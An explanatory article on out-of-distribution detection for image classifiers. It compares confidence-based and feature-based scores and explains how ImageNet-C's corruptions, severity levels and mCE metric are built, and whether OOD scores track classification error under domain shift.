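# Corrupted images as a test of domain shift, and whether out-of-distribution scores track classification error

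## Distribution shift, out-of-distribution scores and the two things they are asked to detect

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and works well on new pictures to the extent that they resemble those examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods flag pictures that do not resemble the training examples. Researchers often test these methods on photographs that they have deliberately blurred, covered with noise or otherwise degraded, because they can easily vary the severity of the damage and still know the correct class.

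*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) uses the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose lens slowly gets dirty. The classifier learned from clean images and now receives dimmer, blurrier ones, although the objects in them still belong to the same classes. Nobody labels the new images, so the operator can't count the classifier's mistakes directly. The operator can ask whether the images have changed or whether the classifier is now wrong more often. The answers can differ, because a thin film of dust may alter every image without lowering accuracy. Techapanurak and Okatani want an alarm only when the deterioration harms classification, since the alarm is a cue to act, for example by retraining the network on new data.

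### Two kinds of shift

Each labelled training example is an image $x$ with its correct class $y$, drawn from the training distribution $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ describes how often each kind of image occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ gives the correct class for an image, or the probabilities of several classes if the image is ambiguous. New images drawn from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID).

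Under covariate shift, images come from a new distribution $p'(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The dirty lens is an example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts as label-preserving, with examples ranging from added noise to cartoon versions of natural images. The images in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ordinary photographs degraded at five levels of severity, are also covariate-shifted. Covariate shift is usually called domain shift when it affects a classifier in use and the practical concern is whether the classifier still works.

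The formal condition that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same does not constrain every input. If the training images include nothing like a view through thick mud, the training distribution does not determine $p(y\mid x)$ for such a view, so there is no original value to compare with the new one. In practice, people keep the label from the clean scene. With enough mud, no human may be able to recover that label from the pixels, and it is then hard to call the classifier's answer a fault.

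Semantic shift occurs when a classifier receives images from classes it was never taught. Techapanurak and Okatani imagine a user photographing a sofa with a phone app that recognises dog breeds. The app may return "bull terrier" with high confidence, and no other answer on its list would be better. Papers differ on how to define this shift formally. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in $p(y)$, which also changes $p(x)$. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in $p(y\mid x)$ with $p(x)$ roughly constant. The first definition suits the sofa, which looks like no dog, while the second suits an example from Anthony and colleagues' experiments, an otherwise familiar metal nut with a kind of defect absent from training. The two kinds of shift can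 also occur together, as in the image stream studied in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), where known and unknown classes all undergo the same change of weather.

Yang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly used covariate shift to test generalisation, where the classifier should still label the image correctly, and semantic shift to test detection, where it should decline to answer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, also treats generalisation and detection as different approaches to a similar problem. A corrupted image of a van does not fit neatly into either kind of test, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it when the classifier has labelled it correctly.

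### Scores from the classifier's output

An OOD score is a number for each image that is higher the less the image resembles the training data. Most common scores use quantities the classifier already computes. The network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of several hundred or more numbers, the image's features $h(x)$. The last layer turns these features into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)=w_k^\top h(x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights for class $k$. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p_k(x)=e^{f_k(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Several papers define their scores to be higher for more familiar images, so the signs of those scores are flipped in the formulas below.

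The oldest of these scores is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k p_k(x).$$

It responds to how clearly the top class beats the others. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The negative maximum logit, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed, drops the comparison with the other classes:

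$$s_{\text{logit}}(x)=-\max_k f_k(x).$$

This score depends only on the strength of the evidence for the top class. The reason to expect it to work is empirical, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that out-of-distribution images tend to produce flatter logits with lower peaks.

Energy, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools all the logits:

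$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The energy score $E(x)$ responds to the total evidence for the known classes and behaves like a smoothed version of the negative maximum logit. Its general formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. Liu and colleagues also derive an identity relating the three scores, $\log\max_k p_k(x)=E(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$. For familiar images, the energy tends to be low and the top logit high, so the two terms offset each other and MSP loses some of the information in each.

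Three invented images, each scored on three classes, show the effect. For the image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. The top probability is 54.60/64.71, or 0.84, and the energy is −log 64.71, or −4.17.

| Logits | Top probability | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4 | −4.17 |
| 1, −1, −2 | 0.84 | 1 | −1.17 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 4 | −4.72 |

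Each logit in the second row is three lower than in the first. The two images therefore have the same MSP, but by energy the second is much less familiar. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, the same network gave a top probability of 1.0 for an image from CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

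The third row, where two classes tie for the highest probability, is more relevant to the camera's operator. If both classes are equally likely to be right, the classifier will be wrong at least about half the time, and MSP drops accordingly. Energy instead ranks this image as the most familiar of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MSP's behaviour here a defect, because when many classes look alike, an ordinary image can get a low top probability merely because its exact class is hard to determine. That is a fair criticism of MSP as a detector of unfamiliar images, but the same behaviour is useful for finding the classifier's mistakes.

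Two further scores need something extra from the network. Cosine similarity, as Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, use it, replaces the last layer by one that compares directions:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=-\max_k \frac{w_k^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

The score depends on the angle between the features and the nearest class direction, not on the length of the feature vector. Using it requires training a network with the altered layer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, this change lowered one network's accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%, but Techapanurak and colleagues point out that one can keep the standard network for classification and use the altered one only for detection.

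Monte Carlo dropout starts from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave the switching on at test time, run the same image through the network several times and average the results. Their argument is that a single pass can give an unjustified probability near 1 far from the training data, whereas the spread across passes reveals that the network's own parameters leave the matter open. Techapanurak and Okatani turn this into a score by averaging the top probability over $M=10$ passes:

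$$s_{\text{MC}}(x)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}(x).$$

The score depends on how confident the typical pass is, which is a slightly odd choice because Gal and Ghahramani wanted to expose disagreement between passes. If half the passes give "van" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give "bus" 0.9, the average of the top probabilities is 0.9. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the maximum would give about 0.5, which would reflect the disagreement.

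### Scores from the features

A second group of scores looks at where the features $h(x)$ lie relative to those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and take the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

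$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

It responds to distance from the nearest class centre, in units of the ordinary spread of the training features. A displacement in a direction in which those features vary a lot counts for little. The formula presumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that presumption statistically and rejected it. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

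$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

It responds to how thinly the training images populate the neighbourhood. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100.

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, sits across the two groups. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, find the subspace $P$ that holds most of the variation in the training features and measure how far a new image's features stick out of it, the residual $\lVert h(x)^{P^\perp}\rVert$. After rescaling by a constant $\alpha$, so that it matches the typical top logit, the residual serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, "unknown", and the score is the softmax probability of that class. An equivalent form, which ranks images identically, is

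$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\alpha\lVert h(x)^{P^\perp}\rVert+E(x).$$

So ViM responds both to unusual features and to weak evidence for every known class. Authors classify it differently. Anthony and colleagues group it with the confidence-based methods because it uses the network's output, but its formula draws equally on feature-based and confidence-based methods.

Wang and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that when a network's last layer has more features than classes, some directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. They regard scores computed from the output as incomplete because those scores do not reflect movement in these directions. This matters for the dirty lens because such movement does not change the prediction either. If dirt shifts the features only in such a direction, a feature-based score may rise steeply while the classifier gives the same answers as before.

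### How to measure a detector

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every image above it. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

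AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a difference at the one threshold in use. Liu and colleagues compared MSP and energy on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six collections of foreign images as positives. The average AUROC was 90.9% for MSP and 91.9% for energy. But at the threshold that passed 95% of the familiar images, MSP also passed 51% of the foreign images, while energy passed 33%. How the scores compare also depends on the classifier's task. Hendrycks and colleagues found the maximum logit and MSP nearly equal on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 90.2% and 90.1%, but on a network for recognising 365 types of scene the maximum logit reached 85.8% and MSP 76.0%.

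A feature-based score can be worse at detecting images that look more different from the training images. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions and tested it on photographs with ink marks. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. They attribute this to colour differences lying largely along directions in which the features vary a great deal, because Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along those directions.

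### Shift label and failure label

Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing which cases count as positive. With a shift label, an image is positive if it comes from a different distribution than the training images, regardless of how the classifier labels it. With a failure label, an image is positive if the classifier gets it wrong. Because failure labels depend on the classifier as well as the image, switching to a better network changes them but leaves the shift labels the same.

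Suppose the camera takes 1,000 images through a clean lens and 1,000 through a dirty one, and the classifier mislabels 10% of the clean images and 30% of the dirty ones.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 900 | 100 |
| Dirty lens | 700 | 300 |

The shift label marks 1,000 images and the failure label 400, and the two labels agree on only 1,200 of the 2,000 images. A perfect detector of dirt, which gives 1 to every dirty image and 0 to every clean one, has an AUROC of 1 on the shift label but only 0.66 on the failure label. If the dirt raised the error rate only from 10% to 12%, the AUROC on the failure label would be 0.53, barely better than guessing, though the detector would still separate dirty images from clean ones perfectly. In the original example, a perfect detector of mistakes has an AUROC of just 0.60 on the shift label. A low AUROC on one label therefore doesn't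 show that a score is bad at detecting the other.

Li and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of what the scores measure. Output-based scores measure label uncertainty, or doubt over which known class is right. Detecting a shift requires a measure of doubt over whether the image belongs to the training distribution at all. An ambiguous but ordinary image has high label uncertainty even though it clearly belongs to that distribution. Valdenegro-Toro shows mismatches in both directions with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The network is highly uncertain about some digits and has very little uncertainty about some garments. Li and colleagues conclude that these scores are the wrong tool for detecting a shift. Their argument is weaker against using MSP to find mistakes, since label uncertainty is at least the right kind of quantity for that.

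*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) presented detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as "two related problems" and proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether MSP could separate correct from incorrect predictions on each ordinary test set, and whether it could separate the ordinary test images from random noise and from images from other sources, such as photographs of scenes.

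| Training data | AUROC for mistakes | AUROC for foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 90% |

The probabilities were unreliable as literal estimates of confidence. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%, and the digit classifier gave random noise a top probability of 91%. The probabilities still ranked images well, and AUROC depends only on ranking. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that MSP was still competitive with more elaborate scores on newer benchmarks.

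One score did well on both tasks, but this design could not separate the two labels, out-of-distribution (OOD) and misclassified. A photograph of a landscape has no correct answer among ten classes of animals and vehicles, so nearly every OOD image was also a classification failure, and the test of error detection contained no OOD images. Covariate shift separates the labels, because a degraded picture of a cat is OOD and the classifier may well still call it a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel listed realistic distortion of the inputs as one way to obtain OOD examples, which applies the OOD label to images that still have a correct class.

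### One image or many

The camera delivers thousands of images, and if dirt accumulates over weeks, its operator can wait for a batch before drawing any conclusion, whereas the dog app must decide about a single photograph. Techapanurak and Okatani therefore average the score over a set of $n$ images, $\bar{s}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i)$, and try to use the average to predict the fraction of the set that the classifier gets wrong. This set-level error estimate does not identify which images are misclassified.

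A score can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Suppose a score measures only the thickness of the dirt, and thicker dirt always means more errors. The average score then predicts each day's error rate very well, but all images from the same day get the same score, so the AUROC for detecting that day's mistakes is exactly 0.5. A different score might rank every mistake above every correct answer within each day, but always spread the day's scores evenly between 0 and 1. That score can be used to find the mistakes if their number is known, but its daily average is 0.5 whether the classifier fails on 5% of the images or 50%.

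However good the score is, the size of the set limits how precise an estimate of this kind can be. For a classifier with a true error rate of 20%, the fraction of mistakes in a random batch of 50 images has a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points in a batch of 1,000.

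## What ImageNet-C contains and what its severity levels measure

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C from the task's 50,000 validation images, which classifiers do not train on. They wrote 15 algorithms that each degrade a picture in one way, and gave each algorithm five levels of severity. Each photograph therefore has 75 corrupted versions, for a total of 3.75 million images.

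The corruptions in ImageNet-C were chosen without reference to any particular classifier. The benchmark measures average performance over 15 ordinary types of image damage, weighted equally regardless of how often a real camera would produce each one. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker tailors to one network, measure worst-case performance instead.

### The corruptions and how the code makes them

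The corruptions fall into four families. Each family also has one extra type, which brings the total to 19.

| Family | The 15 main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

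Most corruption types imitate a physical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, is the closest match to the dirty surveillance camera. However, it is one of the extra types and does not count towards the benchmark's headline score.

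YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the original code with the settings for every level. Gaussian noise is the simplest case. The code scales all pixel values $x$ to lie between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and cuts off anything that falls outside the range. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the image's mean colour $\mu$:

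$$x'=\mu+c\,(x-\mu).$$

With $c=0.4$, the mildest setting, differences within the picture shrink to 40% of their original size. At level 5 they shrink to 5%.

Fog takes more steps. The code first draws a random cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats the process on ever finer grids with smaller offsets. It then rescales the pattern to values $P$ between 0 and 1, adds $a$ times the pattern to the image and darkens the result so that it fits the original range:

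$$x'=(x+aP)\,\frac{m}{m+a},$$

where $m$ is the largest pixel value in the original. If $m=1$ and $a=1.5$, the scene keeps 40% of its contrast, just as under the mildest contrast corruption, but it also has a cloud over it. Every image gets its own cloud, because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted variation within a level as well as between levels.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
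|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast, $c$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Fog, amount $a$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog, divisor for the offsets at each finer grid | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian noise for 32-pixel images, $\sigma$ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last row applies to CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding benchmark for CIFAR-10's small images. According to its official record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption has one file containing the 10,000 test images at each of the five severity levels, in order from 1 to 5. The 19 corruptions together make 950,000 images, according to rbalestr-lab's dataset documentation page, *CIFAR-10-C*. Severity levels are not equivalent across the two benchmarks, since the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C.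 In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that robustness on 32-pixel images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts. An OOD score that separates ImageNet-C from the ordinary validation images may partly reflect this extra compression, especially at level 1, where the intended damage is small. Saving the clean images in the same way before the comparison would remove the difference. So would recomputing the corruptions without compression, but the benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, strongly favour the saved files so that everyone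 tests on identical images.

### The rule against training on the corruptions

ImageNet-C tests how well a classifier handles kinds of image damage it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope easily with a new photo filter, and they wanted to know whether networks can do something similar. They therefore ask researchers not to train networks on ImageNet-C images. They also discourage training on other images with the same corruptions, and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. The 2018 version was stricter and ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. Researchers may use other training data, other distortions such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring. If they need corrupted images for tuning, they can use the four extra types.

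Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments that support the rule. Networks trained on one type of blur did not become robust to other types, so a good result on a familiar corruption would exaggerate how well a network handles unfamiliar ones. The rule also matters for OOD scores. If a network has trained on foggy pictures, they belong to its training distribution, and a detector that doesn't flag them as OOD is correct.

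### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the fraction of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The obvious summary is the average over all 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare each result with that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, because some corruptions are much harder than others. The corruption error (CE) for one type is

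$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, lower is better, and a network worse than AlexNet can score above 100, as the small network SqueezeNet does with 104.4.

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes mistakes count more on corruptions where that error is lower. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severity levels, was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. Lowering a classifier's error by one percentage point on brightness therefore reduces its mCE about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, and that with a baseline whose error is 100% everywhere, mCE would equal the average error.

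A low mCE can come from being robust or simply from being accurate in the first place. To separate the two, relative corruption error subtracts the error on clean images, $E_{\text{clean}}$, from both sides of the fraction:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

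Relative mCE is the average of these 15 numbers. It compares how much accuracy the two networks lose.

As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions. Under noise, a new classifier has error rates of 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% at the five severity levels, an average of 60%. The calculation can use averages instead of sums because the factor of five cancels.

| | Clean images | Noise | Brightness |
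|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's error | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| New classifier's error | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Corruption error | | 60/80 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Relative corruption error | | 40/40 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |

The new classifier has an mCE of 67.5% and makes fewer mistakes on every kind of image. But its relative mCE is 100%, because noise raises both classifiers' error rates by 40 percentage points and brightness raises both by 10.

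In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a widely used network with a clean error of 23.9%, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives an average error of about 61% on the corrupted images, 37 points above its clean error. AlexNet's error rose by 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the two networks.

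The comparison is slightly unfair to ResNet-50. AlexNet already got 43.5% of the clean images wrong, so its error could rise by at most 56.5 points, and under impulse noise it rose by nearly that much. ResNet-50 had a lower clean error, so its error had more room to rise. Some other designs in the same paper avoided the stagnation. For example, ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 with a clean error of 21.0%, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

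### Scores since 2019

Researchers first reduced ResNet-50's mCE by changing how they trained it. *The Many Faces* (2021) reports an mCE of 65.8 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of images with many more classes. The best ResNet-50 entry on the benchmark's leaderboard reached 53.6 by combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting the training images. Its error on clean images was 24.2%, slightly higher than before, so all the gain was in robustness.

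By 2025 the strongest networks were far ahead. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a vision network of the same name with seven billion parameters and compared it with other large pretrained networks. The test kept each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 |
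| EVA-CLIP | 12.1% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 10.7% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 19.6 |

If DINOv3's error were the same on every corruption, its mCE of 19.6 would correspond to misclassifying about 15% of the corrupted images, less than 4 points more than its clean error. ResNet-50's error rose by 37 points. Part of the improvement may come from larger inputs, since the large networks received images 448 or 512 pixels across and the ResNet-50 leaderboard uses 224. Even so, the finding that robustness had stalled at AlexNet's level no longer holds. Clean accuracy still doesn't determine robustness, since SigLIP 2 has a lower clean error than DINOv2 but a clearly higher mCE.

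Weak results also persist in current research, partly because researchers still use older models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C for a CLIP model, a 2021 design that matches images with text. The paper's method for adapting the model to incoming images raised this only to 26.3%. An OOD score tested on such a classifier has many errors to track, whereas DINOv3 makes few errors beyond those it makes on clean images.

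Comparing such figures requires checking how each paper defines "mCE". *ODF-Net* (2026), which tests small networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, defines it as 100 minus the average accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's error, and warns that the two versions are not comparable. Under this definition, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 would be about 61.

### What a severity level measures

The levels order the images of one corruption from mild to strong, but they are not equally spaced. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise rises by 0.04 from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.12 from level 4 to level 5. Some corruptions also vary more than one parameter across the levels. Fog has the same amount, 2.5, at levels 3 and 4, and only its texture becomes rougher. In the elastic transformation, the random distortion of the whole picture falls to a tenth of its size from level 2 to level 3, where much finer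 ripples take over.

Nobody adjusted the severity levels to make each one equally difficult across corruptions. The table gives error rates averaged over all five levels. The ResNet-50 values are its published corruption errors multiplied by AlexNet's error rates, so they are accurate to within about half a percentage point.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% |
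| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 55% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 74% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 77% |

Both networks were tested at every level of every corruption type, yet ResNet-50's error under impulse noise was more than twice its error under brightness. Fog at level 3 and noise at level 3 share a number only because each is the middle setting of its own algorithm. The order of difficulty also depends on the classifier. AlexNet made more mistakes on snow than on glass blur, while ResNet-50 made fewer. Fog reduced AlexNet's accuracy far more than the elastic transformation did, but the two were about equally hard for ResNet-50. Relabelling the levels therefore could not make them measure difficulty for every network.

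Even similar corruptions can start to reduce accuracy noticeably at different severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, measured CLIP's accuracy at each level and found a visible drop from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise. It left out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity range as "negligible to pulverizing".

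Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found an even greater mismatch between visible damage and error in recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They set their own low, middle and high severities for 42 types of damage, including many from ImageNet-C, and tested nine models on multiple-choice questions. Glass blur at low severity lowered average accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered it by 1.6. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity settings lowered accuracy by at most one point. These models do a different task from an ImageNet classifier, so the figures do not transfer directly.

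An OOD score can track severity within each corruption but fail to track classification error across corruptions. Suppose a score always equals the severity level, from 1 to 5, whatever the corruption, and the classifier's error is 30% under brightness at level 4 and 50% under noise at level 2. Within each corruption, the score rises whenever the error rises. But the score is higher for the brightened images than for the noisy ones, even though the classifier makes more mistakes on the noisy ones. An operator who doesn't know which corruption has occurred could not convert the score into an error rate. A convincing test has to pool different corruptions and compare the score with the measured error of the classifier in question.

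### The other "severity levels"

A second benchmark built on ImageNet also has severity levels, but they grade semantic shift. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, collected undamaged photographs of classes that ImageNet classifiers are not trained on. For each class, they averaged a classifier's confidence, usually its maximum softmax probability, over 150 images. A high average means that the classifier readily mistakes the class for a known one, so the class is hard to detect as unknown. They ranked the classes by this average, formed groups of 1,000 adjacent classes, and took the groups at every tenth percentile as levels 0 to 10.

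At level 10, detection is barely better than guessing. The hardest cases include the viceroy butterfly, which closely mimics the monarch butterfly, a known class. All 525 classifiers in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

High severity in ImageNet-C means that a picture has moved further from its clean original, which should generally make the shift easier to detect. On the scale used by Galil and colleagues, high severity means that an unknown class closely resembles a known one and is harder to detect. Their levels also depend on the classifier and the score it uses, so level 5 may contain different classes for different networks. The classifier's error is 100% at every level because the correct class is never among the classes it can predict.

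## What a detector should do with a corrupted image

A detector can accept an image, letting the classifier's answer stand, or reject it, withholding the answer and perhaps sending the image to a person. Researchers agree that a detector should reject a photograph of a class that is not on the classifier's list, because every possible answer is wrong. A corrupted photograph of a known class still has a right answer, which the classifier may or may not give, and researchers grade detectors on such photographs by three different rules. Under the accept-all rule, a detector should accept every shifted image of a known class, while under the reject-all rule it should reject every one. Under the reject-mistakes rule, it should reject the images that the classifier gets wrong and accept the rest.

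A detector that flags every foggy picture fails under accept-all and gets full marks under reject-all. Under reject-mistakes, its grade depends on how accurately the classifier labels those pictures.

### Accept every image of a known class

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced the accept-all rule, under which a detector should reject only images of unknown classes. A full-spectrum test mixes these with ordinary images and covariate-shifted images of known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, also counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because their correct classes are still on the classifier's list. Its example is a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

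*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that treating covariate-shifted images as OOD contradicts machine learning's aim of generalising beyond the training images. A covariate-shifted image still belongs to a known class, so the classifier ought to label it correctly, and a detector that rejects it works against the classifier. The paper also reports that leading detectors relied too heavily on covariate shift, so they easily mistook known classes in an unfamiliar style for unknown ones.

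The rule that a detector should accept corrupted images assumes that the installed classifier handles them as well as it should, which may not be true. A detector that accepted every image in ImageNet-C would score perfectly on that part of the test, but a user running ResNet-50 would get wrong answers for about 61% of the images. The rule does much less harm with a network such as DINOv3, whose error on the same benchmark is closer to 15%.

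### Reject every shifted image

According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first work to consider covariate shift in OOD detection was Generalized ODIN, and it counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities take it for granted that the image comes from the training distribution. They make the assumption explicit with a variable $d$, which is $d_{\text{in}}$ for images from that distribution and $d_{\text{out}}$ for all others. The usual class probability is then a ratio:

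$$p(y\mid d_{\text{in}},x)=\frac{p(y,d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}.$$

In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an image has a probability of only 0.1 of being in-distribution, and a probability of 0.09 of being both in-distribution and in the top class. The classifier reports 0.09/0.1, or 0.9, which is the probability of the class assuming the image is in-distribution. That assumption is probably false. Hsu and colleagues therefore train a network in which each logit is a ratio, hoping that its two parts will behave like the numerator and denominator above, and use one of the parts as the score.

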